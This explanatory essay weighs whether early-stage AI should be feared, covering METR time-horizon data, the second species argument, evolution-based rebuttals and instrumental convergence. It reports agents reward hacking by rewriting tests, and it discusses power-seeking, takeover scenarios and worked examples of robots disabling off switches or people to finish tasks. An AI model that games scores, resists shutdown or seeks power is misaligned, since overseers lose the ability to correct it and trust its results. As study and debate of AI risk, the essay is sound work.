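# Should Humans Fear Early-Stage AI? The Threat Debate and the Argument That Humans and Machines Are Separate Species

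## What is being asked, and what "early-stage" means in 2026

The AI threat debate is about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting harm to humanity as a whole, and how soon. For most of its history, it concerned machines that nobody had built. Companies now sell systems that write software and run experiments with little supervision, and the debate has moved into the general news. In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported for American public radio that fears of AI wiping out humanity "are surging" (*What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*).

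Both sides of the debate over whether AI is a threat compare it to a new species. Those who warn about AI say that a more capable species displaces a less capable one, while those who reassure say that humans and machines are different kinds of intelligence, each with its own strengths, and need not be rivals. Both comparisons go well beyond the machines that exist now. "Early-stage AI" means the systems of today and the next few years, which do not yet exceed people at everything that matters for running the world. Whether people should fear these systems is a narrower question than whether they should fear AI in general.

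### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether AI is dangerous may be asking about present systems, their near successors, or whether machines will eventually outdo people at everything. The evidence about present systems is the record of what they have done. Judging their near successors requires extrapolating from rates of progress, and the question of eventual superiority rests mostly on theory about brains, bodies and computation.

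Much of the alarm in late 2026 is about the AI systems that will soon succeed today's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects statements from that November. In one, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. His view is an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom, Mother Jones reports, expect such risks in a few years rather than a few months. Many of their premises also remain in dispute. Still, pointing out that today's assistants botch simple jobs does not answer Christiano unless one can also show that the next ones will.

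The calmer writers are often answering a different question. Cochrane, in *Fish can't climb trees and AI won't eclipse humanity*, a column for the trade outlet Computing, describes present AI as relatively simple and urges people to treat it as a tool and a friend, but he also grants that machines are already overtaking people "a domain at a time". Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, supposes that machines may one day beat humans on almost every measure, and asks who should then lead. So a person can accept that machines will eventually be superior and still be relaxed about the systems on sale now, while someone who doubts that machines will ever match people across the board might still worry about what a narrow, capable one could do next year.

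### Agents, misalignment and existential threats

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when engineers wrap it in a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. This adds danger because an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone has read them.

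Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running tracker by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, mentions an everyday form. METR's staff have to check each agent's runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent obtains the score without doing the task. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what a person with bad intentions asks.

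An existential threat is a danger of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. A disaster that killed very large numbers of people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition if the survivors kept control and rebuilt.

Stewart describes fear as a bodily reaction in which the heart rate rises, the pupils widen, and blood moves from the organs to the muscles, ready for fight or flight. That reaction suits a threat in the same room, but it is a poor gauge of one that arrives through a series of software releases. Concern in proportion to risk is a judgement that weighs how likely a harm is against how bad it would be, and a person can hold it calmly. Fear can be greater or less than the risk warrants. A vivid film can frighten people about something very unlikely, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction might frighten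 nobody and yet deserve a great deal of work. Most of what follows is about proportionate concern; the probability estimates are discussed under "How much fear is warranted now".

### "Species" as a metaphor

Biologists usually define a species by common descent or by the capacity to interbreed. AI systems have neither in the biological sense. Rival companies build them separately, and a new model comes from a training run rather than two parents. Someone who calls AI a species can therefore only mean a separate lineage with its own abilities and interests. Even that is contestable, because although AI systems clearly have abilities, the two sides disagree about whether a machine has interests at all.

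The metaphor serves as a warning when the speaker compares humans and machines to two species, one of which controls the other's fate. The usual pair is humans and gorillas. Gorillas are stronger, but their survival now depends on what humans decide. Stewart passes on a harsher version from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which the gap between machines and people comes to resemble the gap between people and mice. He also takes up the phrase "digital species" from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, but rejects the tempting thought that goes with it, that the better intelligence ought to win and humans would be selfish to stand in its way.

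The same metaphor reassures when the speaker picks species that live in different ways. Cochrane observes that a fish cannot climb a tree and a man cannot survive alone at sea, so ranking species by intelligence is a mistake. Others cite birds, which navigate across oceans, or ants, which run large colonies without a leader, to argue that species are clever in different ways and none is simply ahead.

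These two uses do not contradict each other. The gorilla comparison is about power when two species want the same things, while the fish comparison is about whether a single scale of intelligence makes sense. Humans and fish have different abilities, but this has not protected fish from trawlers. Anyone who finds this kind of difference reassuring must also assume that humans and machines will not compete for anything that matters to both.

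### What "early" could mean

AI that is weak at most work may still do harm, since harm may take only one ability in one place. Some people who call present AI "early" mean that it is weak, and so harmless. There is evidence that it is weak. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI to six models, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch applies to its employees. Yet The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) recalls several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that autonomous agents drove.

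Others mean that the systems are still easy to switch off. They run in data centres that companies own, and that physical control is unlikely to disappear soon, but people may become less willing to use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. AI researchers are not typical users, so this probably overstates how attached everyone else is, but it suggests how people can become reluctant to switch off a system even when they easily could.

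"Early" can also mean that developers are still shaping the systems and have another chance to change their goals with each new model. OpenAI reports that its documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. Optimists can argue from this sense of the word that there is still time to fix problems, and pessimists that the time is running out. AI systems now also do part of the work of building their successors, which makes it less clear who is shaping them.

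These meanings are easy to confuse, but in practice a system can fit one without fitting another. A computer worm is weak in almost every respect but notoriously hard to switch off. A very capable model on a single guarded machine might be easy to switch off.

### How fast the stage is passing

The most widely cited measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has agents attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

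METR (2026) published these values in January, in version 1.1 of the measure:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth. Its measurements still rose, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May.

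At 80% success the horizons are much shorter. For GPT-5, on the older set of tasks, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's values as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap follows from the shape of the curve. If h is the 50% horizon, METR's model puts the chance of success on a task of length t at

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k measures how sharply success falls off with length. GPT-5's two values imply a k of about 0.8. Taken literally, the same curve would put its 99% horizon at around half a minute. Nobody should trust the curve that far out, and METR declines to publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks. But someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with something important cares more about that end of the curve than about the middle. METR reports that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the higher-reliability horizons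 are growing too, from a lower base.

METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works alone for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also does not mean the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares agents with newcomers who have little context, such as freelancers in their first week, rather than with people who know the project. It also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, so nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted.

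The human completion times are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, argues that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If he is right,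 the early part of the curve overstates AI progress and the later part, if anything, understates it.

A more basic objection is that the tasks are too clean. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce and few mistakes carry a penalty. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. That seems too strong, because the chart has tracked a large and steady change in what agents can do. But it does not measure the chance of an AI takeover, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out.

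METR addressed part of this objection on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models lagged on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

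OpenAI's internal figures show a similar gap. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research, well below METR's spring readings, although the models and tasks differ. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the best-known forecasts badly overstate what AI can do, and that at 80% success OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than they predict. He has a good case that the forecasts overstate current ability, but the same figures are less reassuring about the pace of progress than he suggests. By October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their 50% horizon more than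 doubled in seven months, provided the mix of tasks stayed roughly the same.

The pace of progress may be changing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent eleven weeks inside the company. According to the Indian Express, they found that Anthropic's models have gained on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers who remain in control. If the estimate is right, a year now brings about two years of progress at the old rate, which makes "the next few years" a less stable measure than it sounds. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

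## The case for fear: a second, more capable species

The best-known argument for fearing more capable machines is based on a comparison with gorillas and other animals that humans have already surpassed. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) called this the second species argument. A "species" here is any group of agents with their own abilities and aims, whether or not they are alive or conscious.

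### The premises

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a reference page by a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, breaks the argument into three premises:

- Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
- If another "species" surpasses humans in these abilities, people will no longer control what happens in the long run, and most of what could have made the future good will disappear.
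- AI will become that species.

Dominance has a fairly modest meaning here. When people and other animals need the same land for different purposes, people usually get their way.

The premise about losing control makes two claims, that humans would lose control and that this would be bad for them. The second does not follow from the first, because control might pass to something that looked after people well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) wants to avoid AI systems imposing a loss of power on people who can no longer control them. He does not assume that humans should always keep power.

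### How its supporters put it

Alan Turing compared machines with the human species as early as 1951. He considered keeping them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, quotes this line in *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017) before introducing his own version, the gorilla problem. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces a passage from his book *Human Compatible* in which he describes how the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and concludes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

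Russell starts from a general unease about making something smarter than oneself. The only response that unease supports is to stop AI research, and he wants to continue it, so he asks what exactly would go wrong. He answers that people would give a machine an objective that differs from what they really want, like King Midas's request that everything he touched turn to gold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the analogy in 2015 to argue against the belief that people could just switch off a dangerous machine. AI Impacts quotes him asking why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity". They had reasons to, and humans do have an off switch of a kind, which Bostrom illustrated by miming choking. But humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to be much better at this. He is right that an off switch protects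 nobody if the other side can keep people away from it. It is less clear what follows for any particular machine, because people can observe and confine a machine in ways that chimpanzees never could with the first humans.

Ngo replaces the analogy, which compares only abilities, with four claims. He sees a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future.

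In 2024 Carlsmith simplified the argument further in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Carlsmith's only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump for when he has two sentences to explain the risk. He also regrets how much the story of rival species leaves out, since meeting a new kind of mind could be a reason for curiosity and care as well as fear.

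Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more confident in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case depends less on comparisons with animals than on how companies make AI. They argue that companies grow systems through training and cannot choose what a system ends up pursuing.

### Which abilities bring control?

Among animals other than humans, intelligence does not seem to bring much control over other species. AI Impacts points out that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not clearly dominate them. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled their fate. Intelligence may plausibly bring control only above some threshold, once a species can plan far ahead and invent new tools. But humans are the only example, so we cannot tell which of their many unusual traits gave them control.

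In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, AI and neuroscience researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues go further and deny that superior intelligence decides which species die out. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues know of no species other than humans that drove a less intelligent one extinct.

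The Devonian example shows that a species can do enormous damage without intelligence, but intelligence could still be an advantage to those that have it. The example is also not very comforting, because the plants did the damage without any aim.

A calculator beats everyone at sums but controls nothing, so "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term for whatever humans have that other animals lack. Carlsmith's report has a more useful list: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He says a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks like these, which bring significant power in today's world. The system must also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model must represent fairly accurately what the system could do with power over people. A calculator meets none of these three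 conditions, though how far a modern agent meets them is debatable.

Even a large advantage in such abilities need not end in disaster. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the objection that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a fair point against assuming that a less capable group will die out. But colonised people had roughly the same abilities as their colonisers, so they could learn the colonisers' methods and use the colonisers' own principles against them. Gorillas have never been able to do that with humans, and it is unclear whether the gap between people and machines would be more like the gap between colonised and coloniser or the one between gorillas and humans.

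AI Impacts also asks why the same reasoning doesn't make companies an existential threat, since they are more competent than any individual. Carlsmith answers that companies consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. A company staffed entirely by machines would lack both restraints.

### Does human power come from culture?

A deeper objection is that the argument wrongly credits individual intelligence for human dominance. Carlsmith notes that one person, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and he cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how people struggle without cultural learning. People with much the same brains as ours lived for well over 100,000 years without farming, cities or writing. Humans eventually gained power over other species through a store of techniques that no individual could have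 invented and the ability of large groups to cooperate in using it.

If so, a machine cleverer than any individual would not necessarily be stronger than humanity. It would face billions of people with their armies, laws, factories and libraries, much of which does not fit inside a computer. The objection therefore makes stories in which a single program outwits the world much less plausible.

This objection is weaker once there are many machines. A model trained on text starts with much of the human record without having had to accumulate it. People have to teach others what they learn, which is slow, while engineers can make as many copies of a trained model, with all its skills, as their computers can run. Ngo expects replication and cultural learning among AIs to be important on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that machines can form groups and use or invent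 technology, just as people do. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments* allows for the objection by attributing human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities", and a population of identical copies might coordinate very well.

Hardware may widen the gap. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A single step of thought may take a computer a vast number of cycles, so it would not necessarily think ten million times faster. Still, a machine that worked even fifty times faster than a person would do a year of that person's work in about a week.

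Culture leaves people with one advantage that chimpanzees never had. Chimpanzees teach each other a little, but they build up far less knowledge over the generations than humans do. Humans and machines would both have a large store of knowledge, and people could use the machines' discoveries as well as their own. The gap between humans and machines could therefore be far smaller than the cultural gap between humans and chimpanzees. On balance, the culture objection weakens the analogy with apes more than it weakens the worry about machines. It suggests paying more attention to how well many AI systems work together and what they can reach than to how clever any one of them is.

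### Apes did not build humans

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows an orangutan using a stick, with a caption that asks whether orangutans, given the choice, should have felt safe inventing humans. Orangutans did not invent humans, and Carlsmith considers this a more important weakness in the analogy than any objection involving mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how new intelligent agents come about. In his later essay, he makes the same point about the comparison with an alien landing, writing that "we get to build the aliens".

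Apes did not choose which traits their relatives would develop. They could not test early humans in thousands of situations and discard those that behaved badly. Nor could they decide how many humans there would be or what tools to give them. AI companies do all of this, and they can repeat it with every model. Someone who takes the objection seriously could conclude that the history of apes and humans is no evidence about how AI will turn out.

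The usual reply is that design protects the designers only if they can specify what they want and check that they got it, and both are harder than they sound. Russell quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Russell gives the example of a household robot that must feed hungry children when the fridge is empty. It might cook the family's cat because it has learned that the cat is nutritious but nothing about the family's attachment to it.

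"Design" may also overstate how much control developers have. According to AI Impacts, developers made the systems of 2024 by starting from a random system and repeatedly modifying it towards the behaviour they wanted. They design the training process, but they do not write the resulting mechanism or fully understand how it works. Ngo accordingly thinks of the score that a system is trained to maximise as a tool for shaping its goals, and warns against treating it as a specification of them.

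Testing has a similar gap, because it shows only how a system behaves during the tests. The agents METR caught gaming its scores, for instance, had high marks until a person read through their runs. Carlsmith's premise is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet, will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive enough to release. If that is right, a company can test a product in good faith and still sell a dangerous one.

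Russell proposes to get round the problem of specification by building machines that do not know exactly what people want and have to learn it from how people behave. Invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of costing the owner 10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

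If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner presses it only when the plan is bad, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

A robot that cares only about the owner's good therefore has a reason to let the owner decide. That reason weakens as the robot grows more certain and disappears at complete certainty. It also depends on the owner being able to recognise a bad plan in time.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) calls this approach a genuine structural improvement but finds a limit to it. A machine of Russell's kind tries to estimate its owner's utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is for that person. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some human values, perhaps including liberty and equality, have no common measure. If he was right, no such function exists, and the design is mistaken to assume one, even if it leaves the machine uncertain about which function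 is correct. This problem doesn't seem fatal, since a machine could be very useful if it worked from a rough estimate and regularly checked with its owner. But Russell did not expect a quick solution, and companies have built today's leading models by other methods.

So the fact that people build AI does not settle the matter either way, but it makes the comparison with apes much less informative. That leaves the practical question of how good training and testing are, and how quickly they improve compared with the AI systems. AI Impacts does not treat poor understanding of AI as decisive either, since people have long bred and used plants and animals without a deep grasp of how they work. *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) reproduces an older wording of the second species argument that already allowed for effective safeguards. In that version, more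 intelligent entities end up controlling our future "unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it".

### Conflicting aims

Adults are more capable than infants and control almost everything about infants' lives, and most infants benefit from this. Greater ability gives the stronger party control over the weaker party's fate, but the outcome depends on the stronger party's goals. The argument as AI Impacts reconstructs it has no premise about those goals, so its conclusion that the future would lose most of its value does not follow.

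The psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known critic of AI alarm, pointed to this gap in a conversation with Russell that the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that what one wants and how to get it are logically independent questions, so intelligence does not by definition bring any particular goals. He expected Russell to agree. Pinker's point is consistent with Russell's talk, because the danger Russell describes comes from objectives that people give to machines.

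Most people who make the case for fear include a premise about the AI's goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains from 12 speakers in which a superintelligence with misaligned goals eliminates humanity. Only six chains, from four speakers, relied on the gap in intelligence alone. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* likewise argues that a disaster requires three conditions at once: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal that almost every human would reject, and resistance to correction or shutdown.

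Humans and machines could come into conflict without hatred on either side. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to, and that farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon. Two parties come into conflict as soon as both need something that only one can have. Many supporters of the argument also expect capable systems to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, which would make such conflicts common. The next section covers this claim, known as instrumental convergence.

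*Why They Disagree* includes a common argument that an AI's goals are likely to be bad for people because most possible goals have no place for humans. This argument is weak on its own, because developers train systems on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, rather than drawing goals at random. Ngo gives a more specific reason, that human desires are complex and nuanced and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

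Ngo also ranks his confidence in each of his four claims, assuming the ones before it are true. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, then that such AIs would gain control if they were misaligned agents, then that their goals would be misaligned. He is least confident that they will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, and he worries that his reasoning about goals relies too much on human psychology. He writes that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence, and that a machine may not have that drive.

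Companies have built and sold AI agents since he wrote that in 2020, which makes the claim he trusted least seem more plausible. But an agent that works for several hours on an assigned task is still far from one with large plans of its own. The argument as a whole can also be uncertain even if each claim is likely. Someone who gave each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41% chance.

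### Systems that are still below the human level

The second species argument, read strictly, does not apply to early-stage AI. It concerns machines that surpass people in the abilities that bring control, and present systems lack several of those abilities. The analogy to what humans did to gorillas therefore does not fit current chatbots.

An AI may not need general superiority to be dangerous, however. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that it need only surpass humans in a few strategic domains. Carlsmith's definition also requires only some set of powerful tasks, so a system could meet it through engineering and persuasion, for example, while failing at much else. But he allows in a footnote that the full picture of machines overtaking people may require them to automate more of human thought than his definition implies. His doubt seems reasonable. A system with a few great strengths could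 cause a disaster, but to keep control afterwards it would also have to manage everything it was bad at, or get people to do it.

Physical dependence is the plainest example. Richards and colleagues stress that people supply AI systems with energy, chips and networks, and that a superintelligence would presumably see this and want to preserve humanity. They allow that this could change if machines ran the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping themselves, but they consider that far off and expect each major step towards it to give people a chance to intervene. This is a good argument against extinction in the next few years, but a weaker one against a loss of control, since a system could depend on people while steering what they do. Richards and colleagues accept that manipulation by AI deserves work now.

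People might also give control away. AI Impacts lists a separate argument in which AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. This can start before machines surpass people at everything, because a machine only has to be better or cheaper at one job for people to hand that job over. AI Impacts counters that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are. That has been true so far, but mostly of software whose owners could tell when it was failing them.

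The period before machines catch up is useful for the same reason. Russell recalls HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose mission conflicts with the crew's interests. HAL is clever, but the astronaut Dave outwits it and switches it off. While people can still do that, developers can learn from mistakes in a system's goals with bearable harm, provided that they look for these mistakes and that the same ones appear in both weaker and stronger systems.

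Ngo uses an analogy from Russell to describe how people should respond. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people could doubt that it was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, and still work hard to make the landing go well. But Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to very small risks. He thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%, researchers would probably need to clear up some basic confusion before they could do useful work on making AI safer.

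## The case against fear: machines that did not evolve have no wish to dominate

Several scientists and philosophers accept that machines may one day outthink humans but see little risk of a takeover, because they think the wish to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. People took over the gorillas' forests because they wanted land and timber. A machine that wanted nothing would have no such reason to displace anyone, however intelligent it became.

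### Zador and LeCun's argument

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published the best-known version of this argument, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American in September 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. By this definition, intelligence helps achieve a goal but does not set it.

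Zador and LeCun think intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals got their goals from natural selection. Those that strove to survive and reproduce left more descendants, so these aims became instincts, which even the simplest organisms have. Intelligence evolved because it served the same aims, as horns and claws did. Among primates it also helped individuals rise within the group, which may be why people find it hard to picture great intelligence without ambition.

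AI systems never went through natural selection, so nothing gave them a survival instinct. The two conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in machines, and that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They do worry about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality, but they expect robots to stay under human command even in a world war between armies of superintelligent robots.

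They support the argument with two other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

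The animals show that a clever creature need not want to rule others. They don't show that it can lack a drive to survive, because elephants and orangutans of both sexes will fight or flee to stay alive. Steven Pinker's version of the argument has the same gap. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Pinker's remark that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Boudry concedes in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and will not let anyone rewrite their aims.

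In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, also points out a gap in this argument's logic. Evolution can produce a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean nothing else can. Ruling out a machine that resists being switched off also requires ruling out other causes of that behaviour.

### Two senses of "goal"

Boudry has developed the case furthest. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature has a bundle of standing drives that it carries from one situation to the next, will not give up, and ties to a sense of itself and a deep impulse to stay alive. A program has a narrow target that depends on the context and involves no self. A chess program "wants" checkmate only in the sense that it picks moves likely to lead to checkmate in the current game. In Boudry's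 view, most stories of AI takeover start with a program's narrow target and then treat it as if it were a creature's standing drive.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that we should expect this difference because selection acts on different things in animals and machines. An organism that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on, so all animal abilities evolved to serve survival. In machine learning, developers score a model on tasks such as predicting text or following instructions, not on whether it continues to exist, and they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve that score.

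It may also be unclear what counts as a single AI. Drexler notes that developers increasingly build compound systems, in which dozens of models each start up for one small job and then stop, with no lasting entity behind them. Copies of a model in different places can all receive the same update, so each benefits from what the others encountered. Knowledge can then survive even if no individual copy does, and Drexler sees no use in adding a self that wants to persist. The AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, whom Boudry quotes, expects that even a superintelligent system would just "sit there waiting for some input from us".

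Kaplan's description fits a bare language model, which computes only when it receives text. It fits an agent less well, because the agent's program keeps supplying input until the task ends or something stops it. A lasting plan also doesn't require a lasting self. A company can pursue one strategy for thirty years while its whole staff changes, and a loose assembly of models could do something similar if it kept its instructions and notes in a file. Drexler's stronger claim is that people can get the benefits of very capable AI without building systems that pursue aims of their own. He suggests using some models to draft plans, having people choose among them, and giving other models limited authority to carry them out. That seems feasible, but companies may not choose to build AI this way.

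A sceptic can accept that machines may have almost any ability and still doubt that they would want to dominate. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI set on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need AI to have feelings. They claim that people can predict an advanced system's behaviour by treating it as if it wanted things. Boudry accepts that this works for chess programs, so long as nobody takes it too literally. The two sides disagree about how far the approach applies once a system acts in the world instead of on a board.

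### Instrumental convergence

The main reply to Zador and LeCun is instrumental convergence, which does not depend on inherited drives. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the claim that staying operational and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so capable goal-seekers tend to pursue both. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to driving, where motorists have countless destinations but nearly all of them sometimes stop for fuel. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and preserving one's present desires as the usual candidates for such means.

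Arbital's reference page *Instrumental convergence* gives a more exact definition. A class of strategies, such as "strategies that keep the machine running", is convergent if it contains the best strategy for most of a large set of simple goals. Those goals can be as different as making paperclips, making diamonds and keeping a single button pressed.

Stuart Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot that fetches coffee, in the comments under LeCun's post about the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell modeled the situation as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and some situations carry a reward. The robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot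 off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that the person stops the robot first. The robot's expected reward is then

- 1 − p if it leaves the person alone,
- 1 if it presses the button.

Pressing the button is better whenever p, the chance of interruption, is above zero. If p is only 1%, not pressing scores 0.99 and pressing scores 1, so a machine that picks the higher number will press. Russell stressed that he had given the machine no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

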